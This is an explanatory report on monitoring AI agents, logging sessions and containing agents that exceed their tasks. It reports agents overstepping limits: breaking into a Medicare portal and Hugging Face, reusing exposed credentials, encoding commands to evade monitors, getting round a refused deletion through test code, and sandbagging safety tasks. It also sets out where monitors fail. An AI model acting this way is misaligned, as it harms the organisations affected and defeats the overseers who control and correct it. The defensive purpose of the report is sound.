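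A security team that reads only high-severity alerts would miss an agent that creates a token for a more powerful account, because that alert is rated low. The rating is understandable, since cloud software routinely fetches and creates tokens. The team can instead treat a self-investigation alert followed by a token-creation alert in the same session as urgent. Google Cloud also sends an alert when someone gives an agent the TokenCreator role, which lets its holder create tokens for other accounts. The team can then remove the role before the agent uses it.

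Some of these alerts depend on logs of who read what. Google Cloud leaves these logs off by default for most services, so an operator should check that they are enabled before relying on those alerts.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins or access to a resource the agent doesn't usually use. It also flags failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorized to access, and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account already looks compromised. Microsoft points out that agents sign in without the device, location and multi-factor signals that help identify human users, so the service has less evidence to work with than it does for people.

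A baseline can come to include excessive access. If the maintenance agent had used production rights every night since its first day, using them would look normal. A new agent has no history to compare with, and one whose tasks vary will often look unusual. The comparison with *G* avoids these problems, but it needs an accurate permission list. AWS, which sells a service that uses adaptive baselines, argues that companies need them and that fixed rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents. A company can use both methods, since a baseline may reveal strange behaviour within the agent's permissions, which the comparison with *G* would miss.

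All six of Microsoft's agent detections run "offline", after the sign-in, so they can't stop the first misuse. An administrator can set a policy that blocks later access by agents with a high risk level. Selecting "Confirm safe" in the report tells the system not to flag similar activity again, while "Dismiss risk" closes the case but keeps the detection active. Dismissing the risk is safer if an agent had a good reason to use an unusual resource once.

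Neither Google's nor Microsoft's documentation gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for these detections. An operator can measure them by having a test agent perform each forbidden action once and recording which alerts arrive and how late.

### Why agent logs and system logs are both needed

The agent's log contains the user's request, the agent's stated purpose and the tool call, but not everything the call triggered. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports a finding by the security vendor Sysdig that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Sysdig published this figure in a product announcement without a sample size or method, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The general pattern is easy to confirm, since a single test command can start dozens of programs. At Sysdig's ratio, the maintenance agent's million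 actions a month would produce about seven million process records.

System logs don't show what an agent was asked to do. The kernel records a program deleting rows from a table in the same way whether or not an employee asked for the deletion. Establishing what access the task called for requires the agent's log.

The operator needs a third record for actions on remote services. The table shows one test run in which a test finds and uses a deployment key.

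| Log | Entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's session log | Purpose: check the order page. Command: `pytest tests/orders` | The programs that the test started |
| Operating system's process log | `pytest` started `curl`, which connected to the cloud provider | The purpose, and what the provider did |
| Cloud provider's audit log | The deployment account listed the production servers | The agent and its task |

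The first entry looks like routine testing and the last like routine deployment, but together they show that a test of the order page used a deployment account, which is outside the task's permissions. To link the entries, the operator needs synchronised clocks and a session number, or at least a network address that only one sandbox uses.

Somebody should review a session when its logs don't match, for example when the agent reports that all tests passed but the operating system recorded no test program.

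An agent with administrator rights might switch off or edit logs on its own machine, so the logs should go immediately to storage that the agent's credentials don't let it change. For example, AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes how GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, creates its own channel for events from AI services. Even the account's owner can't modify the channel's event settings.

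### The CERT-In advisory and detection on the receiving side

On 15 October 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a critical advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CIAD-2026-0049). Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that several AI providers had told the agency that their agents exceeded their tasks during research and evaluation and reached live systems of Indian organisations. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials left in application settings and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with too many permissions.

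None of the affected organisations had noticed the access. They found out only because the AI providers reviewed their own records and reported it. In some incidents, agents recovered the same exposed credential more than once and used it in separate operations.

The advisory does not give the number of organisations or records involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. The fact that none of the organisations noticed can't be used as a detection rate, because these cases reached CERT-In through the AI providers. A company that caught an intruder itself might have reported an ordinary attack without realising that the intruder was an agent. Still, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its July incidents hadn't noticed anything either.

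The Indian Express describes two of the cases, citing an unnamed senior official who said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, agents working with information from an American company reached systems linked to an IT firm in Noida that did the company's backend work. In the other, agents found an enterprise's passwords in plain text. The official called the damage relatively limited. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

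The provider running an agent can compare the agent's access with its task. CERT-In advises AI developers to define which systems and actions are permitted for every task and to treat everything else as out of scope, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. The agency also recommends ending a run automatically if the agent finds or uses an unauthorised credential.

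The organisation whose systems the agent accesses has neither the agent's log nor its task, but it can make a similar comparison between what each of its credentials is for and how it is used. Suppose the invented company has a reporting program that reads daily sales totals every night from one server. The program's key ends up in a public repository, where another company's agent finds it. The agent connects from an unfamiliar address and reads customer records one after another. Each login succeeds, so an alarm on failed logins doesn't go off, but neither the address nor the records match the key's expected use.

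To detect this, the company would need:

- a log of successful requests, with the key, the source address and the records read;
- a separate key for each program;
- a record of each key's purpose and usual addresses;
- an alert when a key is used from a new address or for a new kind of data.

CERT-In's advice concentrates on speed. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) describes alerts for unusual numbers of requests per second, bursts of requests that list accounts or records, bulk reads and automated registrations. These would catch an agent that copies a whole database in a minute, but probably not one that reads ten confidential records at an ordinary pace.

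A company can detect an intrusion that exploits exposed credentials and unnecessary permissions if it logs successful access and knows what each key is for. Rajesh Chhabra of the security vendor Acronis, quoted by Aryan (2026) in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, therefore overstates the problem when he says such an intrusion is invisible to security measures. His claim is closer to the truth when the credential belongs to a business partner. If the agents in the Noida case used the American client's access, the Indian firm would have seen a known customer opening its own systems. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another vendor, gives more useful advice, which is that buyers should demand evidence that a product can identify misuse of a valid credential.

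Companies also have to keep logs long enough for a late warning to be useful. Anthropic did not find its earliest incident, from April, until late July. Microsoft keeps its risk detections for up to 90 days, so a company relying on them could have lost the first entries by then. CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. Indian organisations must also report incidents to CERT-In within six hours, but NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes that this period starts when they notice the incident. For the organisations in the advisory, the six hours could not have started until an AI provider's disclosure reached them.

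## Monitoring whole sessions

Rules, credentials and automatic reviewers mostly check one request at a time. Suppose the maintenance agent asks to empty a shared test table to reproduce a crash. That requires an employee's approval, but nobody answers overnight and the request expires. The agent then edits the project's test setup file and runs the tests, and the setup code empties the table. Every check passes because the agent may edit test files and run tests without asking, even though it never received the approval required to empty the table.

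A session monitor reads the whole sequence and can connect the expired request with the later deletion. OpenAI recommends judging a long session by whether each action is allowed and by the outcome its actions are leading towards.

Another attempt after a refusal is a useful warning sign. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University argues that a monitoring system should treat this as a red flag. But Claude Code and Codex both instruct a refused agent to look for a safer way, so an alert on every second attempt would fire constantly. The monitor has to compare the effect of the new attempt with that of the refused one. If an agent is refused permission to empty the test table, reading the table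 would be a safer alternative, but running a test that empties it would have the same effect as the refused request.

Arora expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. Reading one session at a time won't catch either if the activity is spread over several sessions. The maintenance agent's operator could also group sessions by bug report or by the database they access, and review each group together.

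### Why OpenAI paused its long-running model

The model that disguised a token and published results on GitHub was one OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods, and only some staff had access to it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed its tendency to work around restrictions, so the company paused access and rebuilt the safeguards.

The new monitor checks a session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alert was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect and trained the model to remember instructions for longer.

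To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published neither the number of replays nor a catch rate. The model may not have misbehaved in every replay, because its output varies and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly. The designers also knew about these incidents when they built the safeguards, so the test is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar failures.

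The severity grades are debatable too. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran. A "low" grade makes sense for the harm done, but an operator should record the possible harm separately, since the next such command may work.

OpenAI restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention several weeks later. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt people less.

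### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's coding agents. Its March 2026 report, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, said the monitoring covered more than 99.9% of that traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had read and done, including its reasoning, and serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because of OpenAI's own testing, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity.

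If the total was 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. OpenAI published no miss rate, so this figure isn't necessarily the rate of misbehaviour. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees can report only what they notice.

OpenAI found agents that encoded commands to get past monitors and agents that called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. In one case, an automated process sent a model hundreds of requests for the time, and the model began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers suspected that the model was trying to stop the requests. OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

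Readers also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor that same model, because if the model were scheming, the copy acting as monitor might not report it. Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the post, agreed that the company has to watch for collusion and measure it. He still favoured the most powerful models as monitors, since most of the misbehaviour so far came from excessive focus on completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

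The reply fits what OpenAI had observed, because a model fixated on its own task has little reason to protect another copy's. The reply would be less reassuring if copies shared a lasting goal. Using weaker models as monitors has its own risk, since they can be easy to fool. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch, and in March a METR tester fooled them with very basic manipulation.

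#### Sessions that the monitor never read

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by working on without returning control to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. The 99.9% in the March post covers an earlier period, so both figures may be right, but the later one shows that coverage needs regular measurement. The maintenance agent's operator can measure it by counting sessions and verdicts. If the harness started 5,000 sessions in a month, the monitor should have returned 5,000 verdicts.

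Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. The July incidents came from six runs. If Anthropic had picked 0.2% of runs at random, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six.

OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that, for internal Codex traffic, a reviewing model checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space. The check at each summary makes sense because the summary can omit a limit the user set. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would cover very long turns. If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run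 code to examine the evidence.

However, detection doesn't guarantee a quick human response. OpenAI has switched off alerts to human responders for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI, and its other alerts outside frontier training reach people only during working hours.

### What to log

A monitor or investigator can judge a session only if the log connects each action to the request behind it. The maintenance agent's operator would need these fields:

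| Field | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Session number, plus the parent session's number for a helper agent | Which actions belong together |
| The responsible employee and the original request | What the employee authorised |
| Versions of the model, instructions and rules | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Each tool call with its full arguments and result | What the agent did and what it had read |
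| Each approval or refusal, with its source and reason | Which check let an action through |
| Network requests, allowed and blocked | Where data could have gone |
| An identifier for each credential, never the credential itself | Whose access the agent used |
| Changes recorded by the remote service | What took effect |
| Monitor verdicts, including "nothing found" | Whether the monitor reviewed the session |

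Codex can export several of these records, including user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard, so a company can collect them in its central security log. OpenAI's published configuration has a separate setting for logging user prompts, which an operator should check because without the prompt nobody can tell whether the user asked for an action.

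In the example from the start of this section, the session record could look like this:

```
session:    4931          parent: none
agent:      maintenance   model: M-7   rules: v17
employee:   J. Ortiz
request:    "Fix the crash on the order page (bug 2207)"

22:41:07  read bug report 2207            allowed by rule
22:43:50  empty shared table test_orders  sent for approval
22:51:50  same request                    refused: no answer
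22:52:18  edit tests/orders/setup.py      allowed by rule
22:52:40  run pytest tests/orders         allowed by rule
22:52:44  database: 48,210 rows deleted   credential: test-db-4931
22:53:10  monitor: HIGH, refused effect achieved by another route
22:53:11  session paused
```

The monitor paused the session 27 seconds after the deletion, too late to save the table. The edit to the setup file already contained the code that would empty the table, and the tests started 22 seconds after that edit. A monitor that checked the edit within those 22 seconds could have prevented the loss.

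Logs also help explain alerts from other security tools. At OpenAI, when software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the Codex log for the original request, tool calls, approvals, results and network decisions. The security team uses its analysis to decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. In session 4931, an alert about deleted rows would look like ordinary test cleanup to anyone who hadn't seen the refused request.

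OpenAI publishes no accuracy figures for this triage. A triage agent reads text from the session, so an instruction planted in a bug report could influence both it and the maintenance agent. The triage agent therefore shouldn't be able to close a serious alert without a person's approval.

### Thirty days without a baseline

Detection tools built around human behaviour can mistake a coding agent's many simultaneous processes for an attack. Some monitors instead compare a session with the agent's usual behaviour. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning these monitors' rules, starting with the highest-risk agents, but Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running while the data is collected.

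In the earlier monthly example, 17 of the maintenance agent's dangerous actions got past the automatic reviewer. A baseline built from that month would include any unnoticed ones as normal behavior.

From the first day, the operator can use rules that need no history, such as the comparison with the permission list and an alert when the agent achieves a refused effect another way. Starting with narrower permissions also reduces the exposure, but the operator then has to extend the baseline when the agent gets more access. Neither author gives a measurement to support the 30-day period. A monthly job would appear only once in that time, and a new model version may make an old baseline unreliable.

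### Snowflake's two-stage detector

Snowflake, a data platform company, has built a session monitor called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD). It looks for agents that go beyond a legitimate goal and for users who deliberately direct an agent to cause harm. The system first redacts sensitive information such as access keys and user identities. A small model then screens each session and clears those that look harmless. A larger reasoning model examines the rest with additional context, such as the user's role and the limits of any authorised security testing. Each stage returns a decision with evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score.

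Snowflake tested DAAD on two groups. One group was staff who attack systems to test their security, and DAAD analysed about 6,000 of their sessions over three weeks. It initially found risky activity by every tester, but issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. This shows that context can suppress false alarms, but not whether DAAD would catch a tester who went beyond the authorised scope, which is the harder problem.

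The second group was engineers, with about 12,000 sessions. DAAD flagged three of them. One case was a real incident in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two engineers were doing development work that resembled a network scan. One correct alert in three would be a good result for such rare events, but three alerts are too few to establish a rate.

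Three reasoning models also reviewed every session, including those that DAAD had cleared, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but all three models could overlook the same thing. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review found.

DAAD now processes about 18,000 internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. At that rate, the maintenance agent's 5,000 sessions a month would produce fewer than 10 flags a month, which one person could investigate. Snowflake plans to offer DAAD to customers but doesn't publish what share of these flags are correct.

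The two-stage design saves money because the expensive model reads only a few sessions:

**cost per session = screening cost + share escalated × assessment cost**

If screening costs 1 cent, assessment costs 50 cents and 2% of sessions reach the second stage, the average cost is 2 cents. But a dangerous session has to be caught at both stages:

**share caught = share caught in screening × share of those caught in assessment**

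If the first stage catches 90% of dangerous sessions and the second catches 90% of those the first flags, together they catch only 81%. An operator can estimate what the initial screening misses by sending some cleared sessions to the second stage anyway. OpenAI does this with a random 5% of the activity that passes its initial screening, according to NDTV Profit. Three dangerous sessions in a 5% sample would suggest about 60 among all the cleared sessions.

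### Reviewing afterwards or interrupting

A monitor can read a session once it has ended, or read it while the agent works and interrupt.

| | After the session | With power to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours to months | Seconds to about an hour |
| Harm it can limit | Later use of a leaked key, repeated mistakes | The rest of the session as well |
| Computing cost | Lower if the operator samples | Higher, because it must read every session as it runs |
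| Cost of a false alarm | An investigator's time | An investigator's time and stopped work |
| Privacy | Requires stored transcripts | Can discard them sooner, unless an investigation needs them |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives response times for monitoring its most sensitive research work. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. That would have been too slow to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, but it could stop an intrusion that takes days.

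OpenAI's agents carried out such an intrusion in July, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of this incident, so the replay shows only that the system would catch a known case. A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

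Interrupting is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the maintenance agent's model cost $10,000 a month to run, similar monitoring would add about $2,000. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) also lists the costs of storing detailed logs and reviewing alerts, many of them false.

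Late review can cost even more if the company has to search old records. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI began reviewing past activity after its agents gained unauthorised access to government websites, and the review reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day.

#### Who can read the sessions

Both kinds of monitoring require access to prompts, source code and customer data. If the model provider does the monitoring, it may also need to keep that material. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic has since announced a program in which companies with zero-retention policies would keep the data on their own servers or with specific cloud providers.

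OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar approach called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks for customers without data retention examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a pattern across several. The new system keeps content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's infrastructure encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Customers get the full alert and investigate it with their own records, so they still need a good session log.

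### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models generate a chain of thought, which is text that comes before an answer or tool call. This text can clarify actions that are ambiguous in the action log. For example, the edit in session 4931 might look innocent because many ordinary tests empty a table during setup. If the agent had written "approval expired, so I'll clear the table from the tests" in its chain of thought, a monitor would have had a clear reason to pause the session before the tests ran.

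OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In one type of evaluation, the researchers changed something about a task, then tested whether a monitor could find evidence in the reasoning that the change had affected the model's behaviour. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

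The researchers also asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The reasoning behind a reply gave the monitor more information than the reply itself. The overall result had exceptions, including very low scores on a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. The evaluations may also be less realistic than ordinary work.

By September 2026, this source of evidence had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people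 instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol.

That improvement is harder to verify if Astra's reasoning reveals less. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's internal simulation, which could mean that it behaved better or that its reasoning gave the monitor fewer clues. Williams, who had defended the monitoring in March, was "very worried" by September that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it didn't like, according to the AI news publication Transformer.

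A company that rents a model may not receive the full chain of thought, so the maintenance agent's monitor should work from actions and their effects. If the reasoning is available, a suspicious passage can justify an alert, but an innocent one shouldn't cancel an alert based on the agent's actions. In session 4931, the deletion matches the refused request whatever explanation the agent gives.

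## Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

When the monitor paused session 4931, the shared test table was already empty and the agent still held a working database credential. The operator now has to prevent further harm, find out what the agent did and repair the damage.

### The order of work

After a serious alert, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Pause the session. A paused process keeps its memory, which an investigator may need, while killing it destroys that evidence.
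2. Revoke the session's credentials, including tokens that the broker has already issued.
3. Block all egress from the sandbox.
4. Disable the tools concerned in the agent's other sessions, in case one of them is about to do the same thing.
5. Save the sandbox's disk and any logs that aren't yet in protected storage.
6. Find out what the agent changed and what it copied.
7. Restore what it damaged.
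8. Replace every secret it exposed.
9. Tell the people and organisations affected.

The last step often has to start early, because a company whose key has leaked can't wait for a complete investigation.

Rittenhouse and Johnson would start containment on four layers at once, according to Help Net Security's summary of their work. AWS identifies the original as *Agentic Security: Detection and Response at Machine Speed*, a chapter in the *2026 Cloud Security Exchange* eBook from SANS.

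| Layer | Recommended step | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and sessions | Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | The broker cancels the session's tokens and the harness pauses it |
| Network | Block egress | The proxy refuses all traffic from the sandbox |
| Tools and state | Disable tool access and freeze state | The harness refuses every tool call and saves a copy of the virtual machine |
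| Data and logs | Restrict data and increase logging | The test database becomes read-only and records every query |

Each layer of containment covers gaps in the others. An agent whose tokens have been revoked can still send out data it has already read, and blocking its outbound traffic doesn't stop a job it started in the cloud.

### What stays active after the process ends

Killing the agent's process stops the model from proposing further actions, but several things can continue without it:

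- A copied token works until it expires or the service rejects it.
- A database connection can stay open after someone changes the password, so the operator has to close it at the database.
- A scheduled job runs on the cloud provider's machines, often under a role of its own.
- A helper agent has its own process and perhaps its own credentials.
- A build server may be running code that the agent pushed.
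- An employee may approve one of the agent's queued requests the next morning.

To find these, the operator searches the logs for everything the session's credentials created, then repeats the search for each token, job or role it finds. The search is much faster if the company already knows which credentials exist. Saul, who leads the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) that the accounts, keys and tokens AI systems create are often missing from responders' inventories. He recommends recording an owner, a business function and a tested revocation procedure for each credential. His slides contain no case counts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

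Stopping an agent can also do harm. Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt systems that depend on its work, and that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. If the maintenance agent were moving rows between two test tables, killing it halfway could leave some rows in each. Pausing it between tool calls avoids this, but lets the current call finish even if that call is the harmful one. Database transactions also help, because they take effect completely or not at all.

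### Which steps to automate

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without waiting for a person when it crosses a threshold. They reason that an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person might. Claude Code and Codex have a mild version, stopping automatically after repeated refusals.

Whether a step should be automatic depends largely on what it costs when the session turns out to be harmless. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real, *H* the further harm that the step would prevent and *C* the cost of a false stop. Automation pays when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, or:

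**p > C ÷ (C + H)**

Suppose acting at once would prevent $10,000 of further harm in a real incident. If the maintenance agent's sessions last an hour on average, about seven run at a time. With invented costs, the thresholds would be:

| Automatic step | Cost if the alert is false | Share of alerts that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | $50 | 0.5% |
| Pause all seven sessions | $350 | 3.4% |
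| Revoke a key that the live order system also uses | $20,000 | 67% |

Pausing one session is worthwhile even if only one alert in 200 is real. The operator can therefore automate pausing the session, revoking its own tokens and blocking its outbound traffic. A person should decide whether to revoke a credential that other programs use, take a service offline or restore data over a live system. Saul advises settling beforehand who may accept the business consequences of each option, so that an engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning doesn't first have to find someone with that authority.

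JetStream Security sells software that isolates and restarts a single agent. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, JetStream co-founder Jared Phipps compares stopping a whole system to closing an assembly plant because one machine has failed. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison is fair when the other agents hold separate credentials. If they share a compromised credential, the operator may have to stop them all.

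Repairs need a person's approval too, even if an agent prepares them. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can worsen the situation by acting on one wrong decision.

### Restoring data and replacing secrets

The operator can't repair all the damage without knowing what the agent changed. IT Brew reported on a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware in which nine in ten respondents were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could determine within minutes what such an agent had affected. Respondents were judging their own abilities, so the share who could actually do this may be lower.

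The database log lists the 48,210 rows deleted in session 4931. The operator can load a backup into a separate database, compare it with the live one and copy back only the missing rows. Overwriting the live database with the backup would erase anything colleagues had added since.

PocketOS's founder believed that one request had destroyed both his data and its backups, so the maintenance agent's backups belong in a separate cloud account. A backup service in that account can fetch the copies itself, so the agent's environment never needs a credential for the account. A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date.

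How often the company backs up its data determines how much work it can lose. If the last backup ran at 02:00 and an agent deletes a table at 22:52, the company loses nearly 21 hours of changes. Many databases can keep a log of every change, which lets the operator restore the table to its state one second before the deletion.

Companies also need to keep backups for longer than an incident can go unnoticed. If an agent slowly corrupts customer records for six weeks before anyone notices, a company that keeps 30 days of backups has no clean copy left.

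A backup is useful only if the company can restore from it. In 2024, Australia's Auditor-General found that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, made regular backups but didn't test whether it could recover data from them, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. The Auditor-General's office rated the agency's recovery from cyber incidents only partly effective, and the agency accepted its recommendations.

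Reversible operations can avoid the need for a backup. When the maintenance agent asks to delete a table, the tool can instead rename it and move it aside. A separate process deletes it later, using a credential the agent doesn't have. The delay has to be longer than the time a deletion might go unnoticed. With a 48-hour delay, like the one Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion, a table that an agent deletes at six on Friday evening is permanently lost on Sunday evening, before staff return. The delay also doesn't protect against overwriting, so the system needs to keep old versions of changed records.

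Restoring a backup does not undo a leak, so if an outsider may have a secret, the operator should usually disable it immediately, even if some programs stop working until they receive the replacement. The operator should then check the service's logs to see whether anyone has used the old secret since the leak, including to create new keys.

### Three response times

Three measurements show where a response loses time:

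- **Time to detect** is the time to detection defined earlier, from the harmful effect to its recognition.
- **Time to revoke** runs from detection until a test confirms that every credential and job involved has stopped working.
- **Time to notify** runs from detection until someone at the affected organisation confirms receipt of a usable warning.

The first two add up to the period in which the access remains open. Notification can start while revocation is still under way.

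Suppose the maintenance agent needs a production log to explain a crash, but the cloud provider denies it access. The agent finds a colleague's cloud token in an old test file and uses it to schedule a job that copies the log to a test folder every ten minutes. The log contains a key that belongs to the company's delivery partner, and an outside testing firm can open the folder.

| Time | Event |
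|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent creates the job, which makes its first copy |
| 02:04 | A rule raises a high alert. Within seconds, the harness pauses the session, the broker revokes its tokens and the proxy blocks its egress |
| 02:10 | The job makes a second copy |
| 02:12 | The testing firm's software downloads a copy |
| 02:16 | The engineer on call opens the alert and finds the colleague's token in the cloud log |
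| 02:19 | She disables the token |
| 02:20 | The job, which has its own role, makes a third copy |
| 02:25 | She finds the job by searching for everything the token created, disables it and its role, and confirms that the token and the role no longer work |
| 02:32 | She closes the folder to outsiders and finds the download in its access log |
| 02:50 | She and the delivery partner's night desk, which she has told about the leak, replace the key |
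| 03:20 | The testing firm confirms that it has received her warning |

The time to detect is 4 minutes and the time to revoke is 21. The time to notify is 46 minutes for the delivery partner and 76 for the testing firm. The automatic response took seconds but covered only the credentials the company had issued to the session. Disabling the colleague's token at 02:04 wouldn't have stopped the job either.

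A better automatic response would also disable anything that an unissued credential had just created and restrict the folders involved. Nothing important is likely to depend on a job that is four minutes old, so a false alarm would do little harm. Those steps could have prevented the download at 02:12.

### The Medicare portal: from June to September

When the OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the response took weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file.

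OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also started a forensic investigation with help from ASD.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in UTC) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
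| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells ASD | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
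| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the Guardian for the dates on which the agency contacted ASD and OpenAI. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the access and at least another 29 to send a warning. The Australian government didn't detect the access before the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

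Revoking credentials wouldn't have helped, because the agent had got in without an account or password. Services Australia had to close the flaw, and it was working on a fix by 14 September, 87 days after the access. Rittenhouse and Johnson measure such exposure in "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. Here, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it for about 125,000 minutes, so the late warning created a risk even though this agent had apparently done little harm.

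Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A few lines describing the flaw would have been enough for Services Australia to take the portal offline. The agency also waited 11 days after reading the email to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing. An operator can avoid some of these delays by keeping a security contact for each outside system its agent uses, and by phoning if nobody acknowledges the first message.

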